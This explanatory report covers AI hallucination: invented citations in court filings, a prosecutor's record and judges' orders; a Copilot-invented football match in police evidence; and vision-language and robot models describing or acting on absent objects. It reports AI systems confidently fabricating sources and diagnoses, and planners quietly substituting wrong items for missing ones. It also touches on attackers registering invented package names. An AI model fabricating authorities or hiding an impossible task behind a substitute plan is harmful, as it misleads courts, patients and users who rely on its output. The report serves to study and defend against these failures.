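Courts hold the lawyer who signs a document responsible for every citation in it, whichever tool supplied it. In US federal courts, this follows from Rule 11, which requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before filing. The American Bar Association advises that lawyers' existing duties apply to their use of AI, and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. According to UNC Law Library, one US state has gone further and changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

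Using a specialist legal tool does not excuse errors. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. The appeals court said that the risk of errors remained even with tools from trusted legal companies.

A lawyer's response after an error is found can matter as much as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more open. According to Vaquill, the median payment in the US cases involving lawyers is $3,000, which includes both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The largest payment is over $110,000.

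Some lawyers have lost the right to practise. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for being dishonest about four invented cases, neglecting clients and making other false statements, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

English courts have publicly criticised lawyers, ordered them to pay costs their mistakes caused and referred them to their regulators, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Responsibility can extend to supervisors. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), a junior solicitor used an AI tool the firm was trying out, and the firm sent the court two letters with false and misleading information. The High Court publicly admonished the firm, a senior associate and a partner, according to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*.

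Deleting an invented citation may not be enough to correct a document, because the claim that relied on it needs a new justification. The judge in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from 2025, called it a coverup when lawyers removed the nonexistent cases from their filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported.

### A precedent in a prosecutor's file

In England, a public prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the record of an official decision. In April 2026, a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue the case against a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The written record referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision.

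The boy's lawyers did not receive the record until October 7, less than two weeks before the High Court heard their challenge to the prosecution. They found that there was no such case. The court confirmed this in its judgment, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*: "It turned out, and it is agreed, that this decision does not exist."

The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in her record were not in that case either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but gave a "firm answer" that it made no difference to the outcome of the challenge.

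The judges asked whether any of the principles in her record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. Their reasoning, quoted in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), did not depend on which precedent she had meant. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others.

This settles whether the decision was lawful, but not whether the invented case influenced the prosecutor. If she already knew the principles and wanted a citation for them, the case probably changed nothing. If she learned them from a search result, she relied on it and was lucky that they were sound. It is unclear from the judgment which of these happened, so it is also unclear whether *R v J* got past the second stage.

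The judgment does not mention AI. The CPS told the *Guardian* that the error came from legal research on the internet, and the newspaper understood that the search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS already had a strict policy that required people to check AI output for accuracy. But someone who uses an ordinary search engine may not realise that the policy applies to the AI summary at the top of the page.

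Earlier in 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service cited invented cases in an extradition appeal. Somebody noticed before the hearing, and the judge said the citations had no effect on the argument or the judgment.

### Orders that judges signed

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on nonexistent cases. A woman had asked the court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the proceedings through a published notice. The order denied her request, and her husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. Judges in some US courts commonly ask the winning side to draft the order.

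In June 2025, Georgia's Court of Appeals cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. In its opinion, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the court also penalised the husband's lawyer over a frivolous motion. The lawyer had cited still more nonexistent cases on appeal.

This invention clearly passed the first two stages, at least in that the judge made it part of the court's reasons. But the appeals court did not decide that the notice was improper, and the trial judge might have refused the request on the basis of real cases. Even so, the error harmed the woman, who had to appeal to get a proper hearing. If she had been unable to afford a lawyer, the order would probably still stand and no list would include it.

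Two US federal judges withdrew flawed orders in July 2025 and later admitted that their staff had used AI. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals did legal research with ChatGPT, and the resulting order in a securities lawsuit quoted cases that did not exist, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). Neals said that his office had released a draft by "human error" and withdrew it as soon as someone pointed out the problem, according to Reuters (2025).

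In Mississippi, a law clerk used AI to help draft a temporary restraining order for Judge Henry Wingate in a teachers' union lawsuit against a state law. Between them, this order and one from another judge misquoted state law, mentioned people not involved in the case and attributed made-up quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neither order had gone through its judge's usual review.

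Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one that still blocked the state law, which suggests that the invented details in the original did not determine its result. But a restraining order takes effect at once, so a similar error could do harm before anyone corrects it.

Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* reports that Judge Neals banned staff from drafting opinions with AI, and that Judge Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft and someone to print every case it cites. Printing the cases would expose an invented precedent, but it would expose an invented quotation only if someone read the case. It would not reveal that a draft names people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

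### A football match that never took place

The police evidence behind a ban on visiting football fans included an invented match. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. In October, the city's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other services assess large events, decided that Maccabi fans should not attend. West Midlands Police had classified the Villa match as high risk. Their evidence mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

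Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force had found the match through a Google search. In January 2026, he wrote to the committee that he had since learned the match came from Microsoft Copilot.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the evidence for the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood. His letter that month identified eight inaccuracies in what the police had told the advisory group, including the West Ham match. Several others concerned disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam. For instance, the police had overstated how many officers the Dutch had needed. Cooke found that confirmation bias had affected the force's work, meaning it gave too much weight to evidence for a conclusion it already favoured. Mahmood told Parliament that the force had exaggerated the threat from Maccabi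 fans and played down the threat to them.

The invented West Ham match probably had little influence on the ban. When the police explained their classification in October, they pointed to the violence in Amsterdam. Without the match, the advisory group would still have had the force's account of Amsterdam, which was about real events but wrong in important details. Only the match has a known link to Copilot. The force could have caught it by checking West Ham's past results, but that would have removed only one of the eight errors.

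Confirmation bias may also explain why nobody checked. An officer who expects to find earlier trouble or earlier fixtures has little reason to question one more example. If so, the invented example was more a result of careless work than the cause of the decision.

The invented match did more damage to the police than to the case for letting the fans in. The chief constable did not know how his force had produced its evidence, so he gave Parliament a wrong account of where the match came from. Mahmood said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired two days later. The other errors and the force's conduct also contributed to this, so Copilot was not solely to blame.

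### Invented references in a government report

Governments also receive invented sources from consultants. In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

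In October 2025, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

Rudge found this less reassuring. In some places, the new version replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. If he is right, the invented references misled the report's readers, who thought that research supported the claims, but not its writers, who had not used the references as evidence. The real references may support the claims, but somebody would have to read each one to find out. The same doubt applies to the English prosecutor's record, where she named a real precedent only after the boy's lawyers had found that the first did not exist.

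## What happens when a system sees objects that are not there?

Even with a picture as evidence, models describe objects that the picture does not contain. Some describe pictures that nobody gave them. When such a model guides a robot, the robot can act on the error.

### From picture to words

A vision-language model is usually a language model with two extra parts. A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. In the models that Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues studied in *Mirage Probes* (2026), these vectors, called image tokens, come before the question. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, as it would without a picture.

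The picture is only one influence on the next word. After "a dining table with a plate and a", the word "chair" is fairly likely whatever the picture shows, because dining tables usually come with chairs. If the picture has no chair, the image tokens have to outweigh that expectation.

Training may do little to make them. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. Training lowers a model's loss, which is smaller the more probability the model gives to the right answer. The two losses differ by:

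L(ignores image) − L(uses image) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the pictures and gives "yellow" a probability of 95% loses only 0.29 bits per question about a banana's colour. If half the bananas were green, a model that ignored the pictures would lose a full bit. The penalty for ignoring the picture is smallest where a guess is usually right, so the model may never learn to check whether a banana is green.

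### Counting invented objects

Object hallucination means treating an object as present in an image when it is not there. The first widely used measure, CHAIR, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It compares the objects in a model's captions with those in human labels and descriptions of the same images:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

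Suppose a model writes "a table with a plate, a cup and a chair" about a picture with no chair, and correctly writes "a dog on a sofa" about another. It mentioned six objects and invented one, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/6, or about 17%. One of its two sentences contains an invented object, so CHAIRₛ is 50%. Recent work such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) prompts models for detailed descriptions and counts whole captions instead of sentences. A long caption is more likely to contain an error, so these scores are not comparable with the original ones.

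*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) objected that CHAIR favours short captions and depends on how the tester words the request. In its alternative, POPE, testers ask yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Beyond Logits* (2026) explains that testers choose the absent objects to ask about in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a chair when the picture shows a table.

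Suppose that half of 100 questions concern absent objects. A model says yes to 48 of the 50 objects that are present and to 10 of the 50 that are not:

accuracy = (48 + 40) / 100 = 88%

That sounds good, but the model accepted a fifth of the absent objects.

POPE's questions are also directly about whether an object is present, which tends to be easier for language models. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) separates these questions from ones that presuppose the absent object, such as "What colour is the chair?" Some newer tests are harder still because they delete an object from a photograph and leave the surroundings that suggest it.

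Recent models still tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an object is present. *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026) covers part of a picture and tests whether a model can infer what is behind the cover. Overall, the models had a higher rate of reporting an object where there was only background than of missing one that was there. Models have more trouble with several pictures at once. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.4%) and GPT-5 (63.1%) did best, but newer models have since replaced both.

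### Pictures that nobody attached

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models with no image. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Asked to identify a celestial object, three models named Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

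The researchers then added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Most models now failed 90% to 100% of the time, perhaps because the instruction implies that there is evidence. The consumer versions of the models noticed the missing picture more often than the versions that developers use, but telling them that there was one attachment largely removed this advantage. Consumer products can also fail without being told this. In June 2026, Gangwar reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* that both chatbots produced strange pictures when people asked them to restore a photo but attached nothing.

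In a medical version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro was asked to describe five kinds of nonexistent medical image and give a diagnosis, 200 times for each kind. It diagnosed a disease clearly more often than it reported a normal result or refused, combined, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the common diagnoses. Every prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so these results don't show how often the model would invent a diagnosis without that statement. But a failed upload could create the same situation if the software still indicated that an image was attached.

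Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. This overstates how much they can work out from the text, because some guesses are right by chance. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with the pictures would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing at random. The paper's counts for three of the tests also imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its usual accuracy on them.

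Ahmed and colleagues examined the role of luck in the answers of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one model answered correctly without the picture. With five random guessers, at least one would have been right on 70%. On open-ended questions, where luck helps much less, at least one model was right 17.5% of the time.

In the result that drew most attention, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists on new questions from the same test by more than 10% on average. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took this as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". The result is strong evidence against the test, whose wording evidently gives away many answers, but weaker evidence of how often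 an ordinary model ignores an X-ray that it does have.

The 60% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a similar experiment from 2025, in which the company removed the images from questions about charts. Its older model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The two experiments used different questions and settings, and both differences probably affected the results. The choice of judge may have affected them too. When Ahmed and colleagues used the MIRAGE judging instructions with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, human reviewers agreed with fewer than half of the mirages it identified. GPT-5 may well be a better judge, but nobody has published the same check for it.

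A wrong image can be as dangerous as a missing one, for example when a hospital's software sends another patient's scan. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models a black image, a wrong image of the right kind or an unrelated image. The models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of them, failed on 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images of the right kind and 24% of unrelated ones. The scoring partly explains this order, because an answer about a wrong image passed if it described what that image showed.

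The paper's training experiments suggest that models answer questions about missing pictures largely because their training never included such questions. Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with the right pictures raised its failure rate from 45% to 96%. When the training also included black images and taught the model to decline those, it stopped failing on black images but still failed on 92% of wrong images. The overall rate fell to 6% only when the training included wrong images as well, and the model then declined 22% of valid questions, up from 2%.

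### Planning with objects that are not in the room

In many robot systems, a perception program lists the objects in the room. A language model combines the list with a person's instruction and writes a set of goals, which other programs turn into movements. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested the goal-writing step with 12 models and 2,574 altered tasks from two household simulators. Some instructions mentioned an irrelevant object that was not in the room. In other tasks, the researchers removed one needed object from the list, or all of them, and the correct response was to make no plan.

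They used a version of CHAIRᵢ, the share of objects in the model's goals that were not in the room. These are some of the results from the harder simulator, VirtualHome:

| Model | Unaltered task | Irrelevant absent object mentioned | One needed object removed | All needed objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
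| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The larger models mostly ignored an irrelevant object, but many of them invented the objects that an impossible task required. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to invent objects, much as reasoning training made Qwen2.5 more likely to invent tools. One small model's written reasoning shows how this can happen. After stating that the washing machine was not on the list, it continued, "Maybe it's implied but not listed".

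Even a plan that names only real objects can be wrong. In cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented no objects, it still made a plan about a third of the time when all the needed objects were missing, and 94% of the time when one was missing. One model was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, and it turned on the shower. Another was told to pick up a cat. It wrote that there was no cat, then set a goal of picking up a pair of trousers. A program that reads only the goals would fetch the trousers, though a person who read the full reply would have noticed the problem.

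All of this was done in simulation, and most of the models received the room as a text description. The researchers scored the goals without having a physical robot carry them out. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Models that output movements directly

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a written plan that anyone could check. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), testers instructed a simulated robot arm to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. When they put the bottle back and replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements.

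This is almost the reverse of the error with the chair. In a caption, expectations from language override the picture, whereas here the robot repeats a learned movement that depends little on the words or on what is in front of it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation and real-world experiments. When the instruction named a visible object other than the one that usually went with the scene, every model tested still mostly picked up the usual one.

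In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six models an empty instruction, and the robot started moving every time. Two of the models, both versions of GR00T, also moved the robot when the instruction was impossible. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six.

A robot that fails an impossible task may have refused it or may be clumsy. To distinguish the two, *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each impossible instruction with a possible one in the same starting position. It counts a refusal only if the robot can do the possible task and does not attempt the impossible one.

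### A search for a missing cup

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the red cup in the sink, but the cup broke yesterday. The perception program lists a table, a plate, a bowl and a sink. The planner still writes the goal "cup in sink" and fills in the table as the cup's most likely location. The robot goes to the table and finds no cup.

If the program stops searching only when it finds the cup, the robot will search the shelf, then the next room, and keep going until its battery runs out. If the planner accepts a similar object, the robot may put a bowl in the sink instead. If a model outputs movements directly, it may close the robot's gripper where the cup used to stand.

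A robot looking for a cup needs a way to report that the cup isn't there. *VLN-NF* (2026), a test for agents that follow directions through buildings, includes a "not found" response. But just adding this response can make an agent give up too early, because it can rarely tell from one look that something is absent.

*VLN-NF* cites a study in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts. Suppose that one instruction in seven sends the robot to a room without the object, and that a search finds an object that is there 90% of the time. After one failed search, the chance that the object is absent is:

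(1/7) / (1/7 + 6/7 × 0.1) = 62.5%

A second failed search raises the probability that the cup is absent to 94%, if the two searches are independent. They may not be, since both could miss a cup hidden behind a bowl.

Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a robot told to put knives in a nonexistent dishwasher might leave them in an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall. They report no real accident of this kind. If one happened, investigators would need records of the robot's goals and camera images to tell whether the cause was a hallucinated object, a faulty gripper or a poor view.

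## Which safeguards catch an invented item before anyone acts on it?

A robot can check the model's output against the world by looking for a cup before planning what to do with it. Developers can also add safeguards earlier, by training the model to abstain or giving it documents to consult, and later, by having a person approve the result. The hardest inventions to catch are usually those that look normal when they are checked.

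### Training a model to abstain

Ordinary scoring rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued, so an obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Public tests such as *AA-Omniscience* already do this, and developers can do it during training.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Suppose a model answers a question twice, once with "I don't know" and once with an invention. The abstention scores half a point above the average of the two, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. If abstentions also scored −1, neither answer would beat the average and the model would learn nothing from them.

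In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia and rewarded them more for abstaining on questions that the model usually got wrong.

| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions with retrieved documents | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same questions | Abstaining scores the same as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
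| Llama 3.1 8B, same questions | Abstaining scores better than an error | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions that need several searches | Abstaining scores the same as an error | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, same questions | Reward for abstaining depends on the question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

For every 1,000 questions, Zhang and colleagues' method prevented 157 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones, which would be a good tradeoff in most settings.

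The size of the reward for abstaining matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave a fixed 0.05 points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that had not yet learned to search declined 99.9% of the questions. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". Early in training the model seldom finds the right answer, so training mostly compares abstentions with errors, and the abstentions always score higher. Once the model abstains every time, all its answers get the same score, and it can't learn from them.

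To avoid the trap, Zhang and colleagues first measured p, the share of attempts in which the model got a question right, and set:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts abstaining too often. With γ at 0.2, the preferred setting, abstaining earns about 0.45 points on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, and 0.13 on one that it gets right half the time. The average score for attempting a question equals the model's chance of getting it right, so abstaining scores higher only if that chance is below about 25%. The training therefore still favours answering some questions that the model will probably get wrong. With γ at 1, the threshold is 50%. A hospital might well prefer that setting, which reduced the share of wrong answers to 15.9% but also reduced the share of right ones to 45.8%.

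The same reward can affect models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the reward cut Qwen3 4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, with 41% unanswered, but it made a smaller model, Granite 2B, abstain on every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

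A trained model can still be unreliable when it answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the questions it attempted in one test rose from 22.3% to 40.2% after training, so it still got most of them wrong.

These tests consist mostly of questions that have an answer, so they are indirect evidence of how a trained model would treat Clutterine. In the image experiments described earlier, models that learned to decline black images still described wrong images, which suggests that developers need to train models on the exact kind of case they worry about.

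### Unlearning invented package names

Unlearning makes a trained model less likely to produce particular outputs. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to invented packages. The model writes code, and a program checks PyPI for every package named in that code. Training then makes the invented names less likely and the real ones more likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the original model would write. When a prompt stops producing invented packages, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

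In a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% of the packages named, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. In a 16-billion-parameter model, they fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older approach, retraining another DeepSeek model on text without invented packages, cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7% but lowered its score on a coding test from 72.6% to 45.7%.

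Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented items, and tested on 40 rewordings of those prompts. The improvement survives a change of wording, but it may not extend to different programming tasks.

The method also depends on a trustworthy registry. If an attacker registers an invented name before the training, the lookup labels it as real and the training makes the model *more* likely to recommend it. Nothing in the process would reveal this, so Spracklen and colleagues advise using a copy of the registry that somebody has checked for such names.

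### Retrieval and web search

Retrieval lets a model copy a real name from a document instead of recalling one. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, the researchers added entries from a package registry to the prompts of eight small models. The average rate of invented packages across four programming languages fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, the largest improvement among the seven defences tested. The smallest Gemma 3 model's rate for Rust fell from 39.9% to 2.9%.

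The Rust results alone made the problem look nearly solved, but for JavaScript seven of the eight models got worse, and the same Gemma model rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect the cause was how their system searched npm.

Retrieval can also increase a model's wrong answers by making it abstain less. Before any training, retrieval raised the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly across Wei and colleagues' four tests from 32.1% to 37.7%, but also raised the share it answered wrongly from 53.1% to 54.1%. But in the same tests, retrieval cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%.

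Web search works in a similar way, except that the model usually decides when to search. It can help a lot, as with the coding assistants that mostly found the right download address when they searched and almost never did when they didn't. A security company's undated test, *Slopsquatting: When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages*, reports that coding agents with search invented about half as many packages as models alone, and that an assistant connected to live registries invented the fewest. But the testers ran the agents by hand, and only on the ten of 100 tasks where the models alone had done worst. Some of the improvement may be luck, since a model that had an unusually bad run on a task would probably do better on a second try.

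Jung and Gonen list three settings where search is less useful. A search for a rare term may return a few matches that the model still misreads. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real things, so the model wrongly treats them as nonexistent. Hospitals or security agencies may not allow a model to search the web. Search also fails when somebody has planted a source, as in the bixonimania hoax.

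### Asking the same question several times

A model that knows a fact tends to give the same answer each time, while a model that is making something up may give a different one. To calculate the semantic entropy of repeated answers, software sorts them into groups with the same meaning (usually with the help of another language model) and applies the formula:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a hospital's system asks ten times what Clutterine, an invented drug, treats. Four answers are muscle spasms, three are allergies, two are anxiety, and one is that the drug does not exist. The entropy is about 1.85 bits. For a real drug, nine answers have the same meaning in different words and one differs, which gives about 0.47 bits. If the system withholds answers when the entropy is above 1 bit, it withholds the one about Clutterine and gives the one about the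 real drug.

If all ten answers had named muscle spasms, the entropy would have been zero and the invented answer would have passed the check. This happens often with software packages, because models may repeat the same invented name every time. Repeated sampling would miss these names, but it would be much better at catching names that come up only once.

Wei and colleagues found that an untrained Llama model gave fewer wrong answers and abstained more often when they took the majority answer from more samples. After ordinary training for accuracy, the model almost never abstained, however many samples they took. Repeated sampling is therefore a weaker safeguard for a model that has learned always to answer. It also multiplies the computation required. Chakrabarti found that later inventions in a long answer have lower entropy than the first, so repeated sampling is less likely to catch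 them.

### Asking another model

A developer can ask the model to review its own answer. This lowered the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 25.6% for the eight small models. Making the models always pick the most likely token lowered it by the same amount.

Switching to a different model may not help much. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a coding assistant around Llama 3.1 8B and gave it 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to provoke inventions. When a check rejected the assistant's packages twice, the system passed the prompt to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed the check in 71 of 85 cases. If the larger model's failures had been independent of the smaller model's and occurred at the smaller model's overall rate of 28.7%, it would have failed about 24 times.

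Raj and Sahu blame the similarity between the two models, which both came from Meta and often invented the same names. That is probably part of the reason, but prompts that one model gets wrong are also likely to be hard for any other. They did not test a model from a different company. Such a check would also have limits, because Churilov found that models from different companies invent some of the same names. A second model is most useful when it has information the first did not, such as the patient's original file.

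### Reading the model's internal state

Models often carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar, and a small classifier can detect it and stop the answer before the model writes it. This needs only one pass through the model, so it takes less computation than asking ten times. Brzezinka's classifiers usually ranked real names above invented ones, although the spelling alone may explain much of that success.

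Because the signal measures familiarity, a detector strict enough to stop most invented drugs may also stop obscure real ones. It may also pass an invented disease that has been on the web for years, because the disease appeared in the model's training data. Partly familiar subjects are difficult too. A detector that checked only Andrej Karpathy's name would have found nothing wrong before the model credited him with someone else's paper. Developers also need access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models do not normally give customers.

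### Looking the name up

An existence check looks an item up in an outside record, so it does not depend on what any model knows. A program can search a registry for a package, the pharmacy's catalogue for a drug, or a legal database for a court case, where it can also compare the parties, court and year. Such a lookup takes almost no effort and would have exposed *R v J* before the prosecutor's decision.

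The program first has to extract the name from the model's output, and it can easily get this wrong. The first version of Raj and Sahu's system gave up on 79% of prompts, largely because it mistook ordinary words and abbreviations for packages. For example, when a user typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", the program flagged "and" as a hallucinated package. Better extraction and a list of 24 packages whose import names differ from their registry names reduced the figure to about 30%.

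Failing to find a disease or court case is also weaker evidence that it was invented than failing to find a software package, because no catalogue of diseases is complete and courts do not publish every decision.

### Why existence is not enough

An existence check is weak mainly because it proves only that something with that name exists. That thing may be real but wrong for the job, like the old package `tabula`, or it may be an attacker's package under a name that a model invented. A planted source can pass the check in the same way.

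Raj and Sahu tried to measure how many invented package names a registry lookup misses. Their system flagged 179 names, and 89 of them were not on PyPI. The other 90 were on PyPI, but the system flagged them because their registry information looked suspicious. Raj and Sahu conclude that a lookup alone would have caught only half of the invented names.

Raj and Sahu's own list of names casts doubt on this. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, the name used to import the genuine package Pillow. Another 18 were for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also import names for genuine packages. If the model had written import statements, many of these 54 flags were false alarms on correct code. Raj and Sahu acknowledge not inspecting every flagged package. The weakness is real, but "half" is probably too high an estimate.

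A second check can examine information about the package itself. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features, but a simple rule using only two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, did just as well. Neither would be reliable for long, because PyPI's public data rarely lists maintainers, genuine new packages look suspicious for months, and an attacker can easily add a link. The package's age and number of downloads are also useful clues, and they alerted the engineer at Softjourn.

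Checking whether an item is the *right* one requires comparing it with its purpose. For a court case this means reading the decision to see whether it supports the argument, and for a medicine it means going back to the prescription. These comparisons take longer than a lookup, so it makes sense to do the lookup first and compare only the names that pass.

### Allowing only names on a list

Software can prevent the model from writing a name that is not on a list, rather than checking the name afterwards. Liu and colleagues' program, PackMonitor, does this for install commands, using a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI. As the model writes a name, PackMonitor sets a token's probability to zero if no name on the list could continue with that token, and it lets the name end only where it matches a complete entry.

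In five small models, the rate of invented packages in install commands fell to zero, and answers took only 7% to 28% longer. The design ensures this zero rate as long as the list is correct and complete. The program does not act on import statements, so invented names can still appear there.

The restriction can turn a visible failure into a silent substitution. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that tries to install `google-protobuf`, which does not exist, instead of `protobuf`. Many real packages begin with `google-`, so the program would accept that prefix and intervene only when the next characters matched no real name. The model might then complete the name as some other Google package. Without the restriction, the install command would have failed and someone would have noticed.

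Liu and colleagues found no change in the models' scores on a coding test, but that test uses short functions that do little, so it does not show whether the models installed the right packages. The danger is greater for medical codes, because restricting a model to a list could replace an invented code with a real but wrong one. A list therefore needs a "none of these" entry, and the model has to use it when no code fits.

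A company can be safer if it permits only packages that its own staff have reviewed, because an attacker then gains nothing by registering an invented name on PyPI. However, someone has to maintain the list of approved packages, and programmers have to wait for anything new.

### Tool calls, permissions and confirmation

Before running a tool call, software can compare the tool's name with the list of real tools and the inputs with the required format. If the model has invented a tool, the software can return an error with the correct list, which gives the model a chance to correct the call.

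The program has to confirm that a customer number belongs to the person making the request, because an invented number can pass a format check and belong to somebody else. Better still, the program can fill in the number from that person's login, so the model never has to write it.

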